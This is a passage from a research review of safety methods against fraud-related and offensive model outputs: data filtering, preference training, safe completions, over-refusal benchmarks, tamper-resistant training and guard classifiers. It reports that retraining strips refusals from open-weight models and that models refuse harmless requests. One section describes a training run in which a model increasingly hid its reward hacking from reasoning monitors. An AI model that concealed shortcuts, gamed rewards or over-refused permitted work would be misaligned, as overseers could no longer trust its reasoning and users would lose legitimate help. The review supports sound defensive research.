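- Adding the rewritten pages brought the rate down to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1%, and the moral lessons to 20.0%.

A further step added warning labels inside the harmful passages. The model then generated several possible continuations at a time, and the software discarded the half most likely to lead to a warning label. This reduced the rate to about 8%.

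The rise to 43.8% is the most striking result. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but keeping only pages with a score of 0 also removes mildly sensitive pages, and a filter that removes only the worst pages might do better. Nearly all the models looked safe before the mathematics training, so the benefit lies in how well that safety lasts through further training. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal, since its introduction mentions a modest increase but its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

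Developers can also add helpful text without removing or relabelling anything. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to an ordinary training mix improved a model's alignment and barely affected its general abilities. The documents were meant to make the model behave well in general, rather than to reduce any of the four harms.

### A filter that withstood retraining

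Plain filtering has one impressive success. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. As a safer stand-in, they used the virology and laboratory knowledge covered by a public multiple-choice test.

The researchers filtered the data in two stages. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then sent any training document that contained two or more of those terms to a classifier. More than 90% of documents did not need the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the term list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining collection. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

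The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, and their general knowledge did not measurably suffer. They also withstood 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million words and word pieces of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added in post-training have generally failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguard the researchers used for comparison, but it did not give the filtered models the missing biology knowledge.

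O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is not very many, and anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They think good retraining text would be harder to get. Creating the biology test and its document collection, along with similar material on other subjects, cost more than $200,000. The filtered models also had an obvious weakness, because they could answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

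### Whether the success carries over

O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not give the same protection against harmful behaviour in general. The filtered models were only slightly more resistant to retraining on average, and they were particularly vulnerable to one way of evading safeguards through the prompt. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, and fails for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

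This is a hypothesis drawn from two different experiments. The biology models were four times as large as the others, and one experiment tested factual answers while the other tested compliance. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar view, that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrower behaviours.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) tested a similar approach with image generators, training them on collections from which a filter had removed every image it classified as unsafe. The generators still produced unsafe pictures, apparently by combining what they had learned from safe ones. In a version trained on real images, 23.1% of the test outputs were unsafe. Further training on only safe images raised the share of unsafe outputs in every condition.

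The four harms look much more like this than like virology. A model can learn insults from novels and film dialogue, persuasion from advertisements and charity appeals, and pricing from economics textbooks. Removing all of that text would leave a model of little use to anyone. A fraudster could also easily get text for retraining the model, since any spam folder contains scam e-mails and writing more takes no expertise.

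Filtering might help a little with the technical parts of fraud, such as software for imitating a bank's website, because these appear in identifiable documents. It would do nothing about the message that persuades someone to visit the site.

A filter can do harm if it removes warnings about fraud but keeps the fraudulent text. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pages recruiting for pyramid schemes and 4,000 pages warning about them, including official advice, news reports and court judgments. A word list containing "pyramid scheme" would remove mainly the warnings, because promoters avoid the phrase. Toxicity filters would probably miss the recruitment pages too, since sales talk is rarely rude. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters, reports a similar case in which the pretraining filters let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets that two guard models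 labelled unsafe.

A classifier built to detect pyramid schemes would do better. If it caught 90% of 1,000 recruitment pages and wrongly flagged 20% of 4,000 warnings, it would remove 900 recruitment pages and 800 warnings. These numbers are invented, but a high error rate on warnings is realistic because a good warning usually quotes the sales pitch.

After the filtering, the model could still write a recruitment message. It would have 100 recruitment pages left, and even without them it would need only ordinary sales language and some arithmetic about commissions. But it would have seen fewer explanations of why such schemes collapse, which it needs to recognize a scheme that a user describes without naming. Longpre and colleagues measured the loss of recognition only for toxicity, so its size here is a guess. If the pattern is the same, the model would first stop recognizing disguised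 schemes, which include nearly all real ones.

For pyramid schemes, rewriting pages is better than dropping them. A rewritten page could repeat the promoter's promises and explain why they fail. If every member has to recruit six people, for example, the thirteenth round needs 13 billion new members. A person or classifier would still have to recognise the original page as a pyramid scheme first.

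## Training a model to decline or to answer safely

A model trained on filtered data can still write a recruitment message for a pyramid scheme, so developers use post-training to teach it to decline. This works well on plainly worded requests. Newer methods train a model to give the harmless part of an answer where older models would have refused outright. But post-training mostly suppresses abilities rather than removing them, and people who download a model can undo the training.

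### From example answers to rewards

Suppose a user asks for a script to recruit friends into a scheme that pays members only for signing up others. A model that has only been pretrained might well continue with a sales pitch, because sales pitches often follow similar text on the web.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Someone writes a good reply to the request, perhaps one that declines, explains why most people who join such schemes lose money, and offers help with finding an ordinary sales job. Training then makes each word of that reply more likely after the request. This is the same procedure as in pretraining, applied to a far smaller and better collection of text. It shows the model one good answer but not how bad other answers would be.

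Comparisons supply that measure. The model writes two replies to the request, and a person or another model picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any reply a score. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

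Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $r(x, y)$ is the score of reply $y$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the polite refusal scores two points more than the recruitment script, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices raters made.

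In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Without a brake, this process tends to find strange replies that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

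The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers request $x$ with reply $y$. The starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. $D$ is the collection of requests, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's replies. It is 0 when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

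The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose only two replies are possible, and the starting model writes the script 60% of the time and declines 40% of the time. Declining earns a reward of 1 and the script earns 0. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model declines 64% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it declines 99% of the time. The probability of the script never reaches zero, because the formula multiplies the old probability by a positive number, so a user who asks repeatedly can still get the script.

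Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method uses the solution above in reverse. If a model is the best solution for some reward, one can work out that reward from the model's own probabilities, and so can train directly on the comparisons. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

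$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim C}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $C$ is the collection of comparisons and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training. The other symbols mean the same as before. Each fraction compares how likely a reply is now with how likely it was at the start. Before training both fractions are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the refusal twice as likely and the script a hundred times less likely, the loss falls to 0.46.

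The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so a model can reduce the loss by making the script less likely without making the refusal more likely. The probability taken from the script may go to a third reply that nobody rated.

Both approaches also depend on what the raters notice. A rater who does not recognise a disguised pyramid scheme will probably prefer a fluent, enthusiastic script for it to a refusal, and the model will then learn that preference.

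### Training from written rules

Developers can rely less on people to judge harm by writing down what makes a reply acceptable and having a model apply the rules. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. They then had a model compare pairs of replies using similar principles, and used its choices in place of human judgements about harm.

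A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" is vague. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI instead broke a policy into short, specific statements that a grading model could mark as true or false. For the pyramid scheme, the statements might be "the reply declines to write the script", "the reply contains no recruitment lines" and "the reply does not lecture the user". A weighted sum of the marks becomes part of the reward. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the statements without paying people for new comparisons.

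Unlike the previous two methods, OpenAI's deliberative alignment requires the trained model to know the rules. OpenAI used it for o1 and o3, which are reasoning models, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Every training request belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what is safe. The developers add the specification to the request and tell a model to consult it before answering. They record the reasoning and the answer, and a second model discards examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the specification from the remaining requests before training on them, so the trained model has to recall the rules.

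Anthropic still uses written rules to train its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which its models use to write training conversations and rank possible replies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training as a mitigation alongside safeguards that act while the model is in use, monitoring after launch and action against accounts.

A model can reason only from rules that someone has written. Most Western usage policies do not name the four harms, although a general rule against illicit wrongdoing would cover a pyramid scheme. The model may also lack a fact it needs to apply a rule, such as whether the baker who asks about bread prices has an agreement with the other bakers.

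### Safe completions

In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argued that training a model to choose between answering and refusing makes it brittle, because the choice depends on how the request is worded. In their example, o3 refused a request about igniting fireworks from a distance but fully answered another that asked for the same figures in more neutral words. Similarly, a model may write a recruitment script for a pyramid scheme if the recruiter words the request blandly, but refuse to help a journalist who mentions a "pyramid scheme".

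An alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to base the training on the harm in the model's reply. The developers first train the model on examples of three kinds of answer. The model answers harmless requests in full. If the policy restricts a subject but does not forbid it, the model gives general guidance without operational details. If no part of the request is safe to fulfil, it declines, gives a short reason and suggests something constructive.

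Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. One reward model gives reply $i$ a safety score $s_i$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining the refusal or offering a lawful alternative. The invented scores below show how the product would apply to four replies to the request for a recruitment script.

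| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full script | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal that explains how the scheme collapses and suggests lawful work | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General sales advice that comes close to a recruitment pitch | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The bare refusal scores close to zero, which encourages the model to be useful. But the reply in the last row scores higher than the one in the third. A reply can therefore gain more from being helpful than it loses for a minor violation, although severe violations still score zero.

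OpenAI changed its policy along with the reward. The old policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The new one prohibits replies that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms but may not give targeted help. By the same logic, it could explain how recruiters persuade people to join a pyramid scheme, which is useful to anyone invited to join one. If a user states a harmful intention, the model should decline to give even general information.

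Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their style of safety training. The second pair, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, also differed in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 real safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. A reasoning model graded four replies to each request.

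In the controlled pair, safe completions made replies safer when the user's intention was unclear. On openly malicious requests, safety stayed about the same overall but got slightly worse when the request was about illicit wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. The product in the reward could explain such failures, though the experiment did not test this. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 points on malicious ones, but its general improvements may explain part of the difference.

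Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. This overstates the improvement, because a bare refusal received the lowest mark by definition. The human evaluation is more convincing. Three to five reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared each pair of replies to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour.

| Pair | Judged safe, refusal training | Judged safe, safe completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completions |
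|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating a third less often in the controlled pair, and half as often for GPT-5 as for o3. So the method made replies much more useful and a little safer. The test's categories were illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, with no separate score for fraud.

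For the four harms, the benefit of answering safely instead of declining depends on whether part of the reply would be harmless. A reply to a question about pyramid schemes usually has a harmless part, but a reply to a request for a string of insults would contain only insults.

### The forms a refusal takes

Models now decline in several ways, which a single refusal rate does not distinguish. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful requests. The models complied fully with 17% and partly with 4%. A safety filter blocked another 2%, and in the remaining 77% the model itself did not do what the user wanted. Models declined 95% of requests involving violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialised advice. *AIR-Bench Live* found the same weakness in Claude Haiku 4.5.

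Li and colleagues classified each of the model's own refusals by the reason it gave:

- 70% cited harm, illegality or ethics.
- 23% gave no reason.
- 6% cited the developer's rules.
- 1% cited a lack of ability.

Refusals without a reason came mostly from older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0 to 4% by early 2026.

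About 55% of the refusals offered help with something else, and 39% provided it. The replies in the second group resemble safe completions. For instance, a reply could refuse to write the recruitment script and then explain how to check whether a company's pay depends on recruitment. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.5 sorted the refusals, and its labels matched those of human coders on this feature in only 83% of cases.

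Some tests may penalise this kind of answer. On AIR-Bench, a model that explains why pyramid schemes fail without explicitly refusing could get only half marks, less than one that only refuses, although the explanation is more useful to someone about to join a scheme.

Li and colleagues worry more about tone. They found that refusals often expressed moral disapproval and rarely included the softening that people use when they refuse each other. They studied only the replies, so their work doesn't show how these refusals affect users. An accusatory refusal has a disadvantage when a request might involve fraud, because the person asking may be a victim trying to understand a message.

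### Refusing harmless requests

Two public tests measure over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. XSTest has 450 short prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) explains that 200 of them are unsafe and that the over-refusal score uses only the 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts use an alarming word in an innocent sense, as when a programmer asks how to "kill" a computer process. To build the much larger OR-Bench, researchers had language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones on the same subjects. About 1,000 of the most difficult make up a set called OR-Bench-Hard.

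A guard model can miss mistaken refusals in these tests because, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out, a refusal is itself safe text and the guard model can correctly label it as such. To score these tests, researchers instead look for typical refusal phrases or use a classifier that detects refusals. Phrase matching fails when a model words its refusals unusually.

Current models do very well on XSTest, the easier of the two tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from both tests to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. Each model wrote refusals to between one and seven of the 250 safe XSTest prompts (0.4% to 2.8%), and to between 6.2% and 32.8% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

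The higher figures come from OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts were chosen for their difficulty and include some with debatable "harmless" labels, so they do not mean that models refuse a third of ordinary requests. They do show that over-refusal persists near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, where questions about scams and suspicious investments often fall. The figures also leave out some refusals that a user would notice. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a separate filter blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts before the model received them, so better training of the model would not prevent those refusals.

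Jordan also found that refusals depend heavily on the kind of output the user requests. The study took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send, that the models had sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same subject. The models always answered 263 of the rewritten requests, so they evidently did not treat the subjects as forbidden. Safe completions are meant to draw a similar line, for example between a recruitment script and an account of how recruitment works.

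*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that it is difficult to strengthen refusals for one harm alone by steering a model's internal activations. The study compared 11 sets of refusals and found that different kinds corresponded to different directions inside the model, but steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Training on examples or written rules may be more selective, since it can show the model what falls on each side of a particular boundary.

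### Suppressed or removed

A model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Lee, Bai and colleagues examined this for toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They located components that made toxic words more likely in GPT-2 Medium, a small and already old model, then trained it with direct preference optimisation until it wrote much less toxic text. The training barely changed those components. It slightly shifted the model's internal activations so that they rarely set off the components, and the researchers could restore the toxicity with a small adjustment.

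This result is less surprising given the penalty for drifting, which favors the smallest change that earns a good score. Avoiding a component is a smaller change than dismantling it. GPT-2 Medium is tiny by current standards, so some details may not carry over to a modern model.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited in Jordan's review of earlier research, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model could therefore recognise a pyramid scheme and still write the script for it if the step linking recognition to refusal fails. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that safeguards which leave harmful knowledge in the model remain vulnerable, even those designed to withstand retraining.

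Suppression may be good enough for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. It is a much weaker safeguard for open-weight models, because further training can remove their refusals, sometimes with only a few examples.

### Training that resists tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals survive retraining. Some simulate the retraining during safety training, so that the model learns to keep refusing, and others disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful replies. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well such methods work. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defences. For every combination, they searched for the settings that most damaged safety while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning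 by no more than a tenth.

Each reply to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing it was. All 21 models scored 0.74 or higher under at least one form of tampering. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A smaller experiment with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size does not seem to protect a model.

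TAR, the best of the published defences, reduced the worst score for one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. It also reduced the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone had tampered with it. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose to download a model that performs so much worse, so a developer could not expect the defence to be widely used.

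Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On two of the models, four defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended version's score. Two others lowered the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about the score from guessing on a ten-option test, and the tampered models still wrote harmful replies.

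Some defences did help against much weaker retraining. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut the harm score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. A fraudster can overcome such defences by training for longer, but they may help when safeguards are weakened by accident. Retraining on harmless material also weakened refusals in the study, as school mathematics did in the experiments of Maini and colleagues. A modest defence could keep the safeguards in place when a company adapts a model to its own customer service and does not want to remove them.

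Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, far more than outside teams have found when testing the same kinds of defence.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour more than the behaviour itself. Google reported an accidental case in October 2026, in which a penalty for reward hacking had also applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as the developers intended.

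*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report. Over a small training run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The three figures allow a rough estimate. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts rose in proportion to the features that suggest them, it would have taken 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen slightly, from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

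The run was small, did not contribute to any released model and concerned shortcuts in tasks, not requests for fraud. Still, the same thing could happen in safety training. If a developer penalised every mention of deception in a model's reasoning, the model might stop writing about deception but still compose deceptive messages, and anyone reading the reasoning to catch fraud would lose a useful signal. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's reward for safe completions avoids the most direct form of the problem because both of its scores depend only on the request and the final reply.

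## Filtering requests and replies with classifiers

Even after training, a model may write a scam, so many developers also filter the requests it receives and the replies it writes. The best guard models now catch most harmful text in tests. But harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so even with an accurate filter, most flagged requests are harmless. The best-known guard models also have fixed categories that don't explicitly include price-fixing or pyramid schemes.

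### What a guard model receives and returns

Most guard models are language models that a developer has retrained to classify text. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 receives an instruction, a list of forbidden categories and the conversation. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, adds the codes of the violated categories on the next line. A request for a phishing e-mail should produce "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes.

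A bare verdict gives the developer no way to make the filter stricter or more lenient. However, the guard also computes a probability for each word it might write, and the software can turn these probabilities into a score. Google's guard, which *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes, answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text breaks a rule. At the paper's standard settings, its score is

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

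If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" has 0.6, the score is 0.33. A filter would allow that text at a threshold of 0.5 and block it at 0.3. ShieldGemma scores each kind of harm separately, and the highest score determines whether the text counts as harmful overall.

A developer sets the threshold by running the guard on labelled examples and deciding how many false alarms are tolerable. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, did this for their own guard and seven other models. Iris returns 14 scores, one per kind of harm, without writing any text. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful ones, and at 10% it caught 88.6%. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose the threshold using a sample of their own conversations, because the rate of false alarms may differ in real use.

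Adjusting the threshold works well only if the scores are spread out. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that reasons before giving a verdict, caught 87.3% of harmful requests at the 10% limit but only 46.6% at the 5% limit. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so the safe requests it misjudges score about as high as many of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold enough to let those safe requests through also lets many harmful ones through.

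### Checking the request or the reply

Llama Guard 4 checks a request without a reply, but it needs the request as context when it checks a reply. For example, the reply "Keep it at three euros until March" is harmless unless the request came from a baker who had agreed on prices with competitors, in which case the reply assists price fixing.

Blocking the request saves the computation needed to generate a reply, but it also stops requests that the model would have answered safely, such as a journalist's question about how pyramid schemes recruit. Checking only the reply gives the model a chance to answer well. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that, in some internal tests, filtering requests prevented more violations than filtering replies but also led to more refusals.

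Chat services usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. A guard that needs the complete text must either delay the display or check the reply after the user has read it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard that Alibaba's Qwen team built to avoid this. It checks every token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, and flags the reply once two tokens in a row look unsafe. The streaming guard scored about two points lower on average than the version that reads whole replies.

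The Qwen team also had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies. The streaming guard first flagged a problem in that sentence about 86% of the time. This is fast enough for a scam e-mail, because its opening is of little use without the request for a password. It is less helpful against a single swear word, which may already be on the screen when the guard flags it.

### Fixed categories, written policies and probes

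Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard learn fixed categories of harm from labelled examples. ShieldGemma's developers trained it on 10,500 examples, most of them synthetic, and Qwen3Guard's developers used more than 1.19 million. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text on which reasonable policies differ, and developers who use it can decide whether to block such text. Adding a category to these classifiers normally means collecting new examples and retraining.

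OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead classifies each text using a policy that the developer supplies with it. The model reasons about how the policy applies before returning a verdict, and the developer can read that reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for new or changing harms and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier. The approach suits pyramid schemes well, since a developer could write a definition and a few examples without collecting thousands of recruitment messages.

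OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens, with examples on both sides of the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. It warns that each policy added to the same prompt lowers accuracy somewhat. Its sample spam policy has separate labels for text that contains spam and for requests to write it. Separate labels for fraud would likewise help a victim who pastes in a suspicious message, because the classifier could distinguish this from a request to write one.

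This flexibility takes a lot of computation. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest reasoning setting, while Qwen3Guard wrote 12. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

Probes are much cheaper because they reuse work that the main model has already done. A simple linear probe takes the model's internal activations $h$, multiplies them by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1:

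$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading all 46 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A guard that uses 3.2 billion parameters per token, as Iris does, needs roughly 6.4 billion, about 17,000 times as many. The probes resisted attacks about as well as full classifiers when both refused only 0.1% of ordinary chats. That test covered weapons of mass destruction, so it is only indirect evidence of how well probes would catch fraud or offensive language.

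A probe needs access to the model's internal states, which a customer using someone else's model through an interface usually lacks. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that a probe requires almost no extra computation only for text that has already passed through the monitored model. Model updates can also change the activations a probe depends on. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites earlier advice to retrain probes after fine-tuning and recalibrate them after model updates.

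### How accurate the guards are

Recall means little without the false positive rate, which *AIR-Bench Live* did not measure for its perfect scores. The next table therefore shows the share of harmful text that each model caught in the tests by Ovalle and colleagues while flagging at most 5% of safe items.

| Model | Source of its rules | Harmful requests caught | Harmful replies caught | Computation per item, relative to Iris |
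|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Built in | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Built in | 45.2% | 65.6% | 2.8 |
| Shieldstral 3B | Policy in the prompt | 40.4% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Policy in the prompt | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | Policy in the prompt | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general-purpose) | Policy in the prompt | 66.1% | 39.5% | 14.2 |

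Iris had a considerable advantage because its developers wrote both the test and the policy behind it. Mistral's Shieldstral did slightly better than Iris on ten public test sets with their original labels. Iris scored higher only after Ovalle and colleagues removed the roughly 16% of items whose labels conflicted with their policy. A guard that appears inaccurate may therefore be applying different rules from those used to label the test.

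Fraud was one of the easier harms for Iris to detect. At the 5% limit, it caught 77 of 88 fraudulent requests, while the next best model caught 70. It also caught all 75 fraudulent replies, while the next best caught 59. With so few examples, the lead on requests may be due to chance. The test's fraud category covers usable scam scripts, false documents and impersonation, but its definition does not mention pyramid schemes.

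Other developers' figures are hard to compare. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies in English while flagging 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages it caught 43% and flagged 3%. Many papers give only the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

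The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0% on English requests for its largest guard model and 75.9% for Llama Guard 4. The Qwen score is inflated because, for each test set, the team counted the label "controversial" as safe or unsafe, whichever gave the better score.

OpenAI reports F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on two older test sets. When the model had to apply several policies at once and get every label right, its accuracy was 46.3%. Its accuracy on each policy could be much higher, because a classifier that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time if its errors were independent.

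Outside tests do not always match the developers' rankings. The Qwen team's report placed Qwen3Guard above Llama Guard 4, but in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), with a false positive rate of up to 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of one kind of misuse and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. On another kind, Llama Guard 4 caught 49% and Qwen3Guard caught 24%.

*Exstill* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, suggests that guards differ more in how often they flag harmless content than in how well they detect harmful content. On 21 public test sets, the new guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The new guard's F1 score was within a point of the larger Qwen3Guard model's.

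### Which of the four harms the guards name

Developers build a fixed-category guard to flag only the harms that its policy names. The next table compares the published definitions with the four harms and also covers fraud in the wider sense.

| Guard | Profanity, as distinct from hate | Political sensitivity | Anticompetitive conduct | Pyramid schemes | Fraud in the wider sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
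| Llama Guard 4 | No | False facts about elections | No | No | Yes |
| ShieldGemma | In the 2024 paper, but not a target of the released guard | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard | "Offensive language", in the same category as hate | False political claims | No | No | Not by name |
| Iris Content Guard | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | If the developer's policy does | If the developer's policy does | If the developer's policy does | Yes, in OpenAI's sample spam policy | Phishing and scams, in the same sample |

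The ShieldGemma paper defines "Obscenity and Profanity" as a separate category and includes it in training, but reports no results for it. Only 40 of the test examples had that label. Google's *Model Page* lists four targets for the released classifier: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. Qwen3Guard puts offensive language under "unethical acts" with discrimination, threats and extremism, so a developer who wants to allow swearing but block hate speech can't do it by turning off a category.

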